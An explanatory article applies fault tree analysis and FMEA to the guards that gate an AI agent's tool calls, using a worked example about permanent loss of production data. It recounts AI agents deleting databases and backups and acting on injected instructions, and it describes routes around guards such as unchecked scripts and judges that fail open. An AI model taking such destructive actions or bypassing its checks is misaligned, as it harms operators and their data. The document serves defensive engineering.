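# Fault tree analysis and FMEA for the guards that gate an AI agent's actions

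## Agents, action guards, fault trees and FMEA

Fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) are two methods for working out in advance how a system can fail. FTA starts from one unwanted event, such as a tank bursting, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. FMEA works forwards from the system's parts. The analyst lists how each part can fail and traces what follows. Both methods came out of American military and aerospace engineering in the mid-twentieth century and are still in regular use. An international standard, IEC 61025, codifies FTA. According to *Fault Tree Analysis*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, many safety frameworks require FTA, including those for aviation software and nuclear instrumentation.

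Software built on language models can now run commands, change records and send messages. Those who deploy it have to decide which actions to allow and when to give it wider powers. Safety engineers have faced roughly similar decisions for sixty years, so fault tree analysis and FMEA are worth considering here. Neither method was designed for AI, however, and it is unclear whether they carry over, because the parts under analysis now include learned models, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a learned model can fail.

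### From a proposed action to an executed one

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools such as a shell (the program that takes typed commands), a database or email. The model itself produces only text. Suppose an office asks an agent to free some space on a file server. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the tool is the shell and the argument is a command to delete a folder of old logs. The message has no effect on the server until an ordinary program that surrounds the model, often called the harness, picks it out and runs the command. In the simplest deployments, the harness does this immediately, with whatever access rights the operator has given the agent. The harness then adds the command's output to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next call. A long task may take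 hundreds of such rounds.

Because all the agent's calls pass through the harness, the harness is a natural place to put a check. An action guard is a mechanism outside the agent that checks each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. In the example, the guard receives the deletion command, perhaps together with the user's original request, and the harness executes the command only if the guard allows it. If the guard blocks the call, the harness usually reports the refusal to the model, which may then try something else, including another way to perform the same deletion.

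The simplest guard is an allowlist, which lets the agent use only the tools, commands or addresses on it. An allowlist is one kind of rule layer, a guard made of fixed, hand-written rules with no model in it. A rule might block any deletion outside a temporary folder, or any payment above a set sum. A rule layer gives the same answer every time, but it can match only features that its writers thought of, so it may miss a deletion command inside a script with an innocent name. A judge is a language model that reads the proposed action and returns a verdict. It can take account of what the user wanted, but it is itself a learned model. With human approval, a person sees the proposed call and accepts or declines it.

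A sandbox is a confined environment, such as a virtual machine with no network connection and only a copy of the files. It limits what a call can reach once it runs but, unlike the other guards, returns no verdict on the call. Operators can combine these guards, for instance by using rules for the clear cases, a judge for the rest, and a person for any the judge flags as doubtful.

A guard's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The two rates have different denominators, which matters because dangerous actions are usually rare. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a guard with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% lets one dangerous action through and blocks about 100 harmless ones.

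A rollout gate is a condition that the operator must satisfy before an agent gets more users, tools or permissions. An operator might, for example, restrict an agent to reading files until its guard has come through a set number of test attacks without a miss, and only then let the agent write. A guard rules on a single call, often within seconds. A rollout gate governs which calls the agent is in a position to make at all, and people may settle it only a few times a year. (The gates in a fault tree are logic symbols, and have nothing to do with either.)

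### Building a fault tree

A fault tree begins with its top event, the one unwanted event whose causes the analyst wants to find. The engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories who devised the method explained it with a household water heater. Their explanation survives in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in the first half of the 1960s for a later version of the Minuteman missile.

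The top event, F, is a rupture of the hot-water tank. For the tank to burst, the burner has to go on heating the water and the relief valve has to fail to let the pressure out (A). Both are necessary, so an AND gate joins them. The burner can run on for any of three reasons: the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller (B), the controller fails to work the gas valve (C), or the gas valve fails to close (D). Any one of these will do, so an OR gate joins them. If one writes AND as multiplication and OR as addition, the whole tree is

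F = A(B + C + D)

Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft designers, gives a simple test for choosing between OR and AND gates. An event that will by itself cause the next event up goes under an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out which events are jointly necessary and sufficient and puts them under an AND gate. The guide also describes a component with a safety monitor that catches its failures, so that disaster requires the component and the monitor to fail together. An agent with a guard has the same structure, because disaster requires the agent to propose a dangerous action and the guard to let it pass.

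A, B, C and D are basic events, the points where the analyst stops, and are drawn as circles. "The burner runs on" has causes beneath it, so it is an intermediate event, drawn as a rectangle. A diamond marks an undeveloped event, which the analyst did not break down further because information was lacking or the event seemed too minor. Anyone who relies on a tree has reason to check its diamonds and its choice of events in general. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) caution in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a tree covers only faults that contribute to its own top event, and only those the analyst thought realistic.

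For many purposes, the most useful output of a fault tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would cause that event. Multiplying out the water-heater formula gives AB + AC + AD, so the minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Each has two members, so no single failure bursts the tank. Failure of the relief valve (A) is in all three, so the valve is the obvious part to look after.

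Larger trees are harder to read by eye. Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey, *Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can keep it running. The power supply has no backup, but this is easy to miss because the drawing shows it once under each processor, with an AND gate above the pair. Leaving aside a condition that the machine be in use, the minimal cut sets are the main bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and any two of the three memory units. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend looking at what the members of a set have in common as well as how many there are. If a set consists of identical valves, a single manufacturing defect could disable them all. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate protections at once.

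### Putting numbers on the tree

A tree is useful without any numbers in it. If engineers do have probabilities for the basic events, they can go on to estimate the probability of the top event. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one has no influence on the occurrence of the other, and for independent events the Bell engineers used the standard rules:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
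- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When both probabilities are small, the last term is negligible, so the OR gate's result is approximately their sum. Suppose that over ten years the relief valve has a 1 in 100 chance of seizing, and events B, C and D have chances of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. The OR gate gives about 0.006 (more precisely, 0.00599). The AND gate then gives 0.01 × 0.006, or 6 chances in 100,000 of a burst tank.

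This arithmetic fails if the same event appears in two branches and the analyst calculates each gate in turn without simplifying the tree first. One of Boeing's examples is the expression (A + B)(A + C), which can be read as two protections that share a cause of failure, A, and have separate causes, B and C. Boolean algebra reduces it to A + BC. If each event has a probability of 0.01, the gate-by-gate method gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, but the correct answer is about 0.0101, some twenty-five times higher. Boeing's analysts proved that a shared event at an AND gate always makes the estimate too low, while at an OR gate it makes the estimate too high, which is the safer error. Analysts therefore simplify the expression before multiplying. Simplification only corrects for shared events that someone has included in the tree, so experiments are needed to establish whether two guards on an agent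 really fail independently.

The tank bursts only if the faults exist at the same moment, so it also matters how long each one lasts before somebody notices and repairs it. For two parts that fail at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour, and whose faults last τ₁ and τ₂ hours, Boeing's formula for the rate at which the faults coincide is λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂), provided that each λτ is small. If each part fails once in 10,000 hours and every fault lasts 48 hours, which was Boeing's assumption for faults that normal maintenance would find and repair, the faults coincide about once in a million hours. If one part's faults go unnoticed for 480 hours, they coincide about once in 190,000 hours. A heater with a seized relief valve works normally, so the owner has no reason to suspect a fault until the valve has to open. Similarly, an agent whose guard has silently stopped blocking anything can seem to work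 normally until the guard is needed.

The Bell engineers also calculated how much inspection reduces the chance of a joint failure. Compared with no checks, checking one of the two parts once, halfway through the period, cuts that chance by a quarter. Nine evenly spaced checks cut it by 45%, and instant detection and repair cut it by half. Inspecting the more reliable part helps just as much as inspecting the less reliable one.

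But they warned that people tend to believe printed probabilities, however poor the model behind them, and insisted that the figures in their own study were "not sacred". They did defend using such figures to find the weak points of a design.

### Filling in an FMEA

In an FMEA the analyst fills in a table, with a row for each way in which a part can fail. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration*, set out the usual sequence. The analyst breaks the system down into functions, identifies the failure modes of each component or function (a failure mode is a manner of failing, such as a bearing cracking), looks for the causes, and traces the effects both nearby and on the system as a whole. Scores come next: severity (S) for how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) for how likely the failure is, and detection (D) for how hard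 it is to notice. Their product is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The last step is to propose remedies. Scales often run from 1 to 10, so that the RPN lies between 1 and 1,000. The detection score is easy to read backwards. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*, a hospital project on the handling of tissue samples during surgery, a high score meant a failure that staff were unlikely to catch, and this is the normal convention. For the relief valve of the water heater, with invented scores, a row might look like this:

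| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Stays shut under high pressure | Limescale seizes the moving disc | No release of pressure; tank bursts if the burner also runs on | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

The severity rank is high because a bursting tank can kill, and the detection rank is high because a seized valve gives no sign. A yearly test with a hand lever might bring D down to 3 and the RPN to 81, with no change to the valve. Engineers use the RPN to decide which rows to work on first, although critics dispute multiplying the ranks.

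The entry under "effect" is a little awkward because a seized valve alone would not burst anything. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that FMEA deals with single faults and their effects and does not consider combinations, so a strict analyst could give this row a low severity. FMEA is good at separating the failures of a part that matter from those that do not. Their example is a pair of amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Of these failures, 90% leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless because the other keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring the system down, and the analysts cautiously treat the remaining 5% as equally serious. The chance that a single failure disables the system is then 2 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 1,000 if every failure were counted as critical.

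The same handbook warns that the work is futile if it becomes a matter of filling in boxes. Engineers often use the two methods together. For the Minuteman work, Boeing had each contractor supply a failure mode analysis as supporting data for its fault trees.

### Where the methods came from

FMEA is probably older than fault tree analysis, but its date is uncertain. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed it in the 1940s and set it out in 1949 in a procedure called MIL-P-1629. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts that year but notes that writers disagree on both the date and the originator. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), in *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), places the first formal methods in the early 1960s, when aerospace began to need them. The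 cover of the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists the 1974 and 1977 standards it replaced, but nothing from 1949. The accounts are compatible if the 1949 procedure came first and formal practice became established only with the aerospace programmes. Ford published an FMEA manual for car design and manufacture in 1988, and by 2001 SAE's guidance extended to software.

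The origins of FTA are clearer. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Laboratories and A. Mearns with developing the technique around 1961 for the US Air Force's evaluation of the Minuteman launch control system. The Bell study is dated 15 September 1962. Minuteman was a nuclear missile kept in an underground silo, ready to fire on remote command. Its control system had to act on a genuine command and on nothing else, so FTA was first used on a system that gated a dangerous action.

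The parallel is limited. The top event, an inadvertent launch, meant an accidental one and excluded a launch ordered by somebody without authority. In its plan for the later system, WS-133B, Boeing defined a fault to exclude human intervention. The false commands that concerned the Bell engineers came largely from broken circuits and noise. In one model, they assumed that the line carried an endless random stream of ones and zeros, and they estimated the chance of its forming a valid 56-bit code at about 5.6 in 100,000 for ten silos over ten years. An agent's proposals, by contrast, typically arrive in proper form, so the guard has to tell a bad one from a good one by what it would do.

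The resemblance is uncomfortably close in another respect, the choice of how a safeguard fails. The Air Force's designers had added a launch enable system to keep a safety switch in each silo from arming without a proper signal. They made it fail towards "armed" so that it would not leave the missiles more vulnerable to enemy action. As a result, many single faults would arm the switch, and that branch of the tree consisted mostly of OR gates. Anyone who installs an action guard faces the same choice when the guard crashes or times out. The harness can hold every call, which stops the agent's work, or let every call through.

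Fault tree analysis spread unevenly after Minuteman. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted fault trees sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, based on a course that more than 200 of its staff and contractors had taken. The book became the standard reference on the technique.

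## A fault tree worked from an unwanted action down to guard rules

Few people have published a fault tree for an AI agent. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, an entry in the responsible AI catalogue of CSIRO, Australia's science agency, recommends the method for AI systems in general. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains fault trees in a footnote and credits them to the nuclear industry, which suggests that they are still new to the field.

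*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fault tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that uses AI to destabilise a democratic election. The suggested causes are convincing synthetic media AND a failure of human oversight to detect it, OR micro-targeting of persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. There are no brackets, so on one reading amplification alone would cause the top event. The sketch fills one cell in a table of methods and is too imprecise to derive cut sets from. For the loss of human control over an agent, the same table has a bow-tie, a diagram with causes to the left of a critical event and consequences to the right.

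Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024), in *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign*, worked in the opposite direction by having an agent analyse the fault logic of a simplified self-driving car. For instance, the car's image processor fails if two of its three cameras fail. None of these examples follows a tool call through a guard, so a worked tree for that purpose has to be built from scratch.

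### The system and its top event

In this example, a coding agent maintains a company's web application. It has a shell and a credential (a stored key or password) for the production database, which holds live customer data. The same credential opens the backups. Every call is supposed to go through a rule layer and then a judge, either of which can block it or send it to a person.

Such an arrangement is realistic. *Changelog #0306* (2026), from the cloud hosting company Railway, announces commands that let "humans and agents" manage a Postgres database, restore it to an earlier moment, and manage its backups and their schedules. Agents can connect to Railway's tools through the user's existing login.

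The top event is "production data permanently lost through an agent's action", and this wording determines what belongs in the tree. The tree must include the backups because the loss has to be permanent, and staff can reverse an ordinary deletion in an hour or so. It excludes disk failures and administrators' mistakes because the loss must come from an agent's action. A leak of the same data would need its own tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues remark that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often because they do not check it with whoever has to make the decision. Here the decision is what the guard should let through.

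They also advise working backwards in very small steps. If no water comes from a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching it. A closed valve at the water company may turn out to be the origin, but it comes much further down. Likewise, "the model hallucinated" is not an immediate cause of lost data. Data disappears for good when a destructive command runs and nobody can restore a copy, and the command runs only if the agent proposes it and the guard passes it. That makes three conditions, all necessary, under an AND gate:

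- Production data permanently lost through an agent's action (AND)
  - The agent proposes a destructive call (OR)
    - M: it misreads its instructions
    - W: it picks the wrong target
    - I: it follows an instruction that an attacker has injected
    - O: other causes (undeveloped)
  - The guard passes the call (OR)
    - Both layers miss it (AND)
      - R: the rule layer misses it
      - J: the judge misses it
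    - B: the call never reaches the guard
  - No restorable copy exists (OR)
    - D: the same credential deleted the copies
    - U: the copy will not restore, and no test has revealed this

The database deletes what a valid command specifies, so the tree does not show it as a faulty part. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this a command fault, meaning that a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Under their "No Miracles Rule", the analyst may not count on a lucky breakdown to interrupt the sequence, so the tree leaves out the possibility that a dropped connection saves the data.

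### What stands behind each branch

Under M, the agent misunderstands the job. For example, somebody asks it to clear out expired customer sessions and it deletes the customer records. Under W, the agent understands the job but carries it out in the wrong place, as in several news reports. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes how the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for the test one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a subtler version of the error. A junction is a folder entry that redirects to another folder,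 so the path in a command may look safe to delete when the files it reaches are not.

Event I covers text planted where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a support ticket or a comment in the code. Event O is the tree's only undeveloped event, which is why it is drawn as a diamond.

The guard branch is structured like two valves in series on a pipe, an example that Stamatelatos and colleagues analyze for both unwanted flow and loss of flow. Unwanted flow gets through only if both valves pass it, so the valves go under an AND gate. If the top event is a loss of wanted flow, either valve can cause it by closing, so they go under an OR gate. Similarly, a dangerous call has to get past both the rule layer and the judge, but either can block a harmless one. Adding a second layer therefore lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. If each layer blocks 1% of harmless calls and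 they err independently, together they block almost 2%.

B is placed alongside the two layers in the tree because it defeats both at once. For example, the agent might write a script that a scheduler runs overnight, so the guard never checks the deletion itself. The judge might also time out, and the harness might then let the call through unchecked.

The backup branch has one well-known case, from April 2026. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names the company as PocketOS and adds that the agent found a key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the backups too. Smith's account is from a community blog, so its details call for some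 caution, but the sequence matches event D almost exactly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of months of work on a finished season, which implies that no usable copy existed. In the case Antipov describes, backups recovered only part of the data.

Event D depends on the deletion having gone through. When one input to an AND gate depends on another, Stamatelatos and colleagues have the analyst write the dependent input as "B given A". D therefore means that, given a successful destructive call, the same credential also removed the copies.

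M could be split further into ambiguous requests, forgotten context and so on. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than not deep enough. They point out that a single valve has over a hundred parts, and that nobody has failure data for most of them. A sensible place to stop is where a further split would not change any rule.

### Sixteen minimal cut sets

Written as a formula in the same way as the water heater, the tree is

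T = (M + W + I + O)(RJ + B)(D + U)

Multiplying out gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 products. No event occurs twice in the formula, so none of the products contains another, and all sixteen are minimal cut sets:

| Cause of the proposal | Both layers miss, copies deleted | Both layers miss, copy will not restore | Guard bypassed, copies deleted | Guard bypassed, copy will not restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
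| Misread instruction | M, R, J, D | M, R, J, U | M, B, D | M, B, U |
| Wrong target | W, R, J, D | W, R, J, U | W, B, D | W, B, U |
| Injected instruction | I, R, J, D | I, R, J, U | I, B, D | I, B, U |
| Other | O, R, J, D | O, R, J, U | O, B, D | O, B, U |

Eight sets have three members and eight have four, so losing the data takes at least three faults. An analyst can check a set by reading it as a story. The three faults in {W, B, D} are enough to lose the data because the agent mistakes production for the test system, its script runs on a route that the guard does not cover, and the key it used also clears the backups.

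The opposite list is just as useful to somebody writing rules. A minimal path set is a smallest group of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event cannot happen. This tree has four:

- {M, W, I, O}: the agent never proposes a destructive call.
- {R, B}: the rule layer never misses, and nothing bypasses the guard.
- {J, B}: the judge never misses, and nothing bypasses the guard.
- {D, U}: the agent cannot delete the copies, and the copies restore.

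Nobody can guarantee the first, because it includes a diamond, which stands for unidentified causes. The second is conceivable if the rules are crude enough, say by blocking every deletion in production, but then the agent cannot do part of its job. The third requires a perfect verdict from a learned model. Only {D, U} consists entirely of ordinary system administration.

### From cut sets to guard rules

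The first rule is therefore that the agent's credential must not have permission to delete backups. Without that permission, D cannot occur, and the eight cut sets that contain it disappear. The backup system rejects the command whether the model misread a request, obeyed an attacker or failed in some unidentified way. Better prompts, a newer model or a more capable judge would lower some of the probabilities but would not remove any cut sets.

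The restriction works only if it covers every credential the agent could pick up, not just the one its operators issued. If Smith is right about PocketOS, the agent did its damage with a key it found in the code. The agent also should not be able to shorten how long backups are kept or turn off the backup schedule, since either would destroy the copies too, but more slowly.

The eight remaining sets all contain U, which calls for a trial restore at regular intervals. No rule in the guard can do that work. The other events lead to rules of the more familiar kind:

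| Decision | Rule | Events it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | No credential within the agent's reach can delete backups or change their retention or schedule | D |
| Remove | Work on the test system gets a credential that does not open production | W above all |
| Remove | The harness attaches the production credential only to calls that the guard has passed, so a stray script cannot log in | B |
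| Block | Dropping a production table, deleting a storage volume, or deleting rows with no condition attached | R |
| Block | Every production call while either layer of the guard is down | B |
| Send to a person | Any other deletion in production, with the resolved target and the number of rows on display | R and J |
| Allow | Reading, work inside the sandbox, and restoring a backup into a separate copy | None |

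The person should see the resolved target because of cases like the Windows junctions. A rule that permits deletions inside a temporary folder may well pass a command whose real target is elsewhere, unless the rule follows the redirection first. Restoring a backup can go on the "allow" list if the restore leaves the original unchanged. On Railway, restoring to an earlier point in time creates a separate service and preserves the source database. Restoring over the live data would count as a destructive call.

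*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) starts from a different point but lists similar controls against unauthorised actions by agents: least privilege (giving each part only the access it needs), independent policy gates and kill switches. It also requires gates that the agent cannot waive. The first two controls fit the tree easily. A kill switch helps less here, because if the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, a person would have had to notice it, understand it and react within that time. In the junction case, which allegedly involved Claude Code, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* puts the time at less than two minutes.

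### Illustrative numbers

The rules so far rest on the shape of the tree alone. To see how arithmetic adds to them, suppose the following values, all of them invented. The agent proposes a destructive call once in 10,000 actions, with the four causes equally common. Each layer of the guard misses 10% of such calls, independently of the other, and 0.1% of calls bypass the guard. In 10% of cases there is no restorable copy, split evenly between D and U. Then:

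- Guard passes the call: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.011
- Data permanently lost, per action: 0.0001 × 0.011 × 0.1 = 0.00000011

That is about 1.1 in 10 million. A large fleet of agents might take a million actions a week, and at that rate the company can expect 0.11 losses a week, or about one every nine weeks.

Each of the eight four-member cut sets adds 1.25 in 100 million to the probability of the unwanted action, and each three-member set adds a tenth of that. Analysts often begin with the shortest sets, but here the longer ones matter more. Two layers that each miss one call in ten will both miss one call in a hundred if they fail independently, while the bypass opens only once in a thousand.

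Stamatelatos and colleagues describe several measures of how much an input matters. One sets its probability to zero and records how far the total falls. Another sets it to one and records how far the total rises. Applied to this tree, with the results turned into the average time between losses, they give:

| Input | Assumed value | If halved | If zero | If certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive proposals | 1 in 10,000 | 18 weeks | No losses | 9 minutes |
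| Miss rate of one layer | 10% | 17 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 week |
| Bypass of the guard | 0.1% | 9.5 weeks | 10 weeks | 17 hours |
| No restorable copy | 10% | 18 weeks | No losses | 6 days |

Halving either the rate of destructive proposals or the chance of having no copy halves the losses, and improving one layer does nearly as well. Eliminating the bypass gains only a week, but if it becomes permanent (for example, because the judge has crashed and the harness lets everything through), losses come about ninety times as often. An alarm that detects the bypass is therefore more useful than reducing it further.

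The backup branch is the easiest to improve. Removing D alone lengthens the expected gap between losses from nine weeks to eighteen. U can be estimated by treating the backup as a standby component. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the average chance that such a component is out of order as roughly half its failure rate times the interval between tests. A backup system that breaks silently once in ten years and gets a trial restore once a year is therefore unusable 5% of the time, the figure assumed here. Monthly trials reduce that to 0.4%. Combined with removing D, they lengthen the expected gap to about four years without changing the model or the guard.

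The even split between D and U probably makes the original design look safer than it is. If one command removes a database together with its backups, D is almost certain once a deletion succeeds, and losses occur about once a week. Withdrawing the permission would then reduce losses about twentyfold.

The other generous assumption is that the two layers are independent. At an OR gate, adding the probabilities errs on the safe side even when the events are related. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) uses this in a proof about agents that handle images as well as text. Its gate ignores the model's assertions and requires accepted evidence, called a certificate, for each fact an action depends on. The chance that an unsupported claim turns a refusal into permission is then at most the sum of three terms: the chance that the gate's list omits a fact that matters, the chance of a bypass, and the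 combined chances of a false certificate for each unsupported fact. With invented figures of 0.5% for an omission, 0.1% for a bypass and 1% for each of three unsupported facts, the bound is 3.6%.

An AND gate offers no such protection. If the judge misses every destructive call that the rule layer misses, the guard passes 10.1% of destructive calls instead of 1.1%, and the nine weeks fall to one. Even if only a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, the nine weeks fall to about five.

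Miss rates also depend on whether an attacker caused the call. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns illustrative probabilities to the safety layers of a caregiving robot, much as a quantified fault tree would. For one layer, it cites a measurement in which leading language models missed 12% of out-of-domain requests, and 71% when the requests were disguised. Detecting such requests is a different task from judging shell commands, but if the judge in the example missed 70% of injected calls and 10% of the rest, the expected time between losses would fall from nine weeks to about four.

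### The undeveloped branch

An analyst who draws a diamond can usually name what it stands for, such as a pump whose maker has not supplied the details. A diamond labeled "Other" covers all the causes the analyst did not think of, and with a learned model, no amount of further work is sure to find them all.

The "other" branch may not be small. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that automatically generates test scenarios for agents, includes an analysis of 170 episodes from twelve models that an automated judge had marked unsafe. Four main causes accounted for 143 of them: weak reasoning about authority (48), susceptibility to pressure from an attacker (40), misinterpretation of context (29) and insufficient reasoning about consequences (26). The remaining 27, or 16%, fell outside these four. Misinterpretation belongs roughly under M or W in the tree, and pressure from an attacker under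 I. The tree has no branch for an agent that understands the request but oversteps its authority or does not think through what a command will do. On that rough matching, "other" would take in 101 of the 170 episodes, including the 27 outside the four main causes. The episodes came from constructed tests of many kinds of harm, so the proportions are weak evidence about deletions in real use, but they show that a short list of causes can easily miss most cases.

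Most of the rules still work despite this. The backup system and a rule against dropping production tables both work regardless of why a deletion command arrived, so they cover the O row of the cut sets just as they cover the others. Only rules aimed at a particular cause, such as a filter for injected text, don't cover that row.

The probability is much less reliable. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains that a quantitative result depends heavily on the failure models of the basic events, which the analyst defines separately from the tree's structure. "Other" has no such model. The company could count destructive proposals in its logs, and the count would include those from unnamed causes that have already occurred, but it might not hold for the next AI model or kind of task.

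The guard's miss rates are also uncertain, because engineers write rules against failures they can imagine and tend to test judges on the same ones. If both layers miss everything in "other", which makes up a quarter of destructive proposals in the example, the chance of a permanent loss rises from 1.1 to about 26 in 10 million per action. The company then loses data about every three days instead of every nine weeks. Taking backup deletion away from the agent would still remove eight of the sixteen cut sets.

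## FMEA applied to an agent's tools and to its guard

The fault tree for lost production data leaves out an agent that copies the same records twice and a guard that blocks harmless work all day, because neither leads to data loss. An analyst who uses FMEA also finds such failures. The tools and the guard each need an FMEA table, because the agent can misuse a tool and the guard can break down or give a wrong verdict.

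### The tools, call by call

Most of the failure modes worth listing for a tool come from how the agent calls it. The agent can pick the wrong target, supply wrong arguments, make calls in the wrong order, repeat a call, or leave one out.

Suppose the coding agent from the fault tree has to move last year's orders out of the live database. It should copy them to an archive table, compare the row counts, and then delete the originals.

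| Failure mode | What the agent does | Effect | How staff would notice | Guard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Deletes from the archive, not the live table | The archive loses its copies | Somebody looks for an old order | Allow deletion only from the live orders table |
| Wrong arguments | Sets the cutoff date a year too late | Current orders vanish from the website | Customers complain within hours | Count the matching rows first; above a set limit, send the call to a person |
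| Wrong order | Deletes before copying | The orders survive only in backups | The row counts disagree, but too late | Allow deletion only of rows already in the archive |
| Repetition | Copies again after a time-out | The archive holds every order twice | Slowly, through wrong sales reports | Block a second copy with the same job number |
| Omission | Never compares the counts | Deletion destroys any orders that failed to copy | No sign | Block the deletion until the harness has compared the counts itself |

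A guard checks only the calls an agent proposes, so it never receives a call that the agent omitted. The rule has to apply to a later call that depends on the omitted one, which is why the last row blocks the deletion.

Omission is also common. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted agents' failures into nearly the same five types, with "wrong tool" in place of "wrong target". They ran six models from 2025 through 580 scenarios with simulated tools, in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Missing calls made up 46–48% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 and about 57% of those of GPT-5.2 Pro. For DeepSeek-V3.2, missing calls were a smaller share of failures (36–39%), while repeated calls (30–32%) and wrong tools (24–25%) were larger shares. Calls in the wrong order made up at most 4.4% of any model's failures, but they can be serious, as when an agent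 cancels an order before checking that it is eligible.

These proportions changed by only a few points when the researchers moved a model to a different software framework, so they seem to depend mainly on the model. An analyst should therefore rescore how often each failure occurs whenever the model changes. Task length also matters. Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 82.3 out of 100 on one-step tasks to 51.2 on seven-step tasks.

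Naik and colleagues then built three guards from their list, which is roughly what an FMEA is supposed to lead to. One checked a call's arguments, another checked for required calls that the agent had skipped, and the third checked for irrelevant or redundant calls. If any guard flagged a problem, the agent received the reasons and could revise its plan. After two unsuccessful retries, the harness blocked the call and alerted a person.

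The guards raised the models' overall scores by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less effective for every model and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guards turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes (19.9%) and caused 2 of the 429 previously successful scenarios to fail.

That is a worthwhile gain for little overhead, but it doesn't measure how often the guards miss dangerous actions. Most of the failures were botched tasks. A scenario counted as recovered only if the agent corrected itself and finished, so one in which the guard rightly and permanently blocked a call could still count as failed. All three guards run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes them LLM judges, although the paper describes them as "rule-based". The same model generated the scenarios and scored the results,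 so the results might not reveal its blind spots. Its scores agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

### The guard as a part that fails

The fault tree used a single event, "misses it", for each layer of the guard. An FMEA table can list the reasons for a miss separately, since they call for different remedies. Some of these reasons depend on what happens when the guard gives no verdict. A guard fails open if its failure lets calls through, and fails closed if its failure holds them.

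| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How staff would notice | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out | The judge is overloaded, or the call is very long | No verdict | An error message | Hold the call, retry once, then send it to a person |
| Failing open | The harness treats a missing verdict as approval | Calls run unchecked | No sign; the agent works normally | Run a call only on an explicit "allow", and regularly send a harmless test deletion that the guard should block |
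| Misreading a command | A redirected path, or a deletion inside a script | The guard approves a dangerous call | The damage appears | Show the guard the resolved command, and block any command that will not resolve |
| Stale policy | Somebody has withdrawn a permission since the guard loaded its rules | The guard approves a call that nobody now authorises | An audit, perhaps months later | Check the permission again at the moment of execution |
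| Silent change of judge model | The supplier updates the model behind an unchanged name | The miss rate and false alarm rate shift | No sign | Fix the model version, and repeat the guard's tests before accepting a new one |

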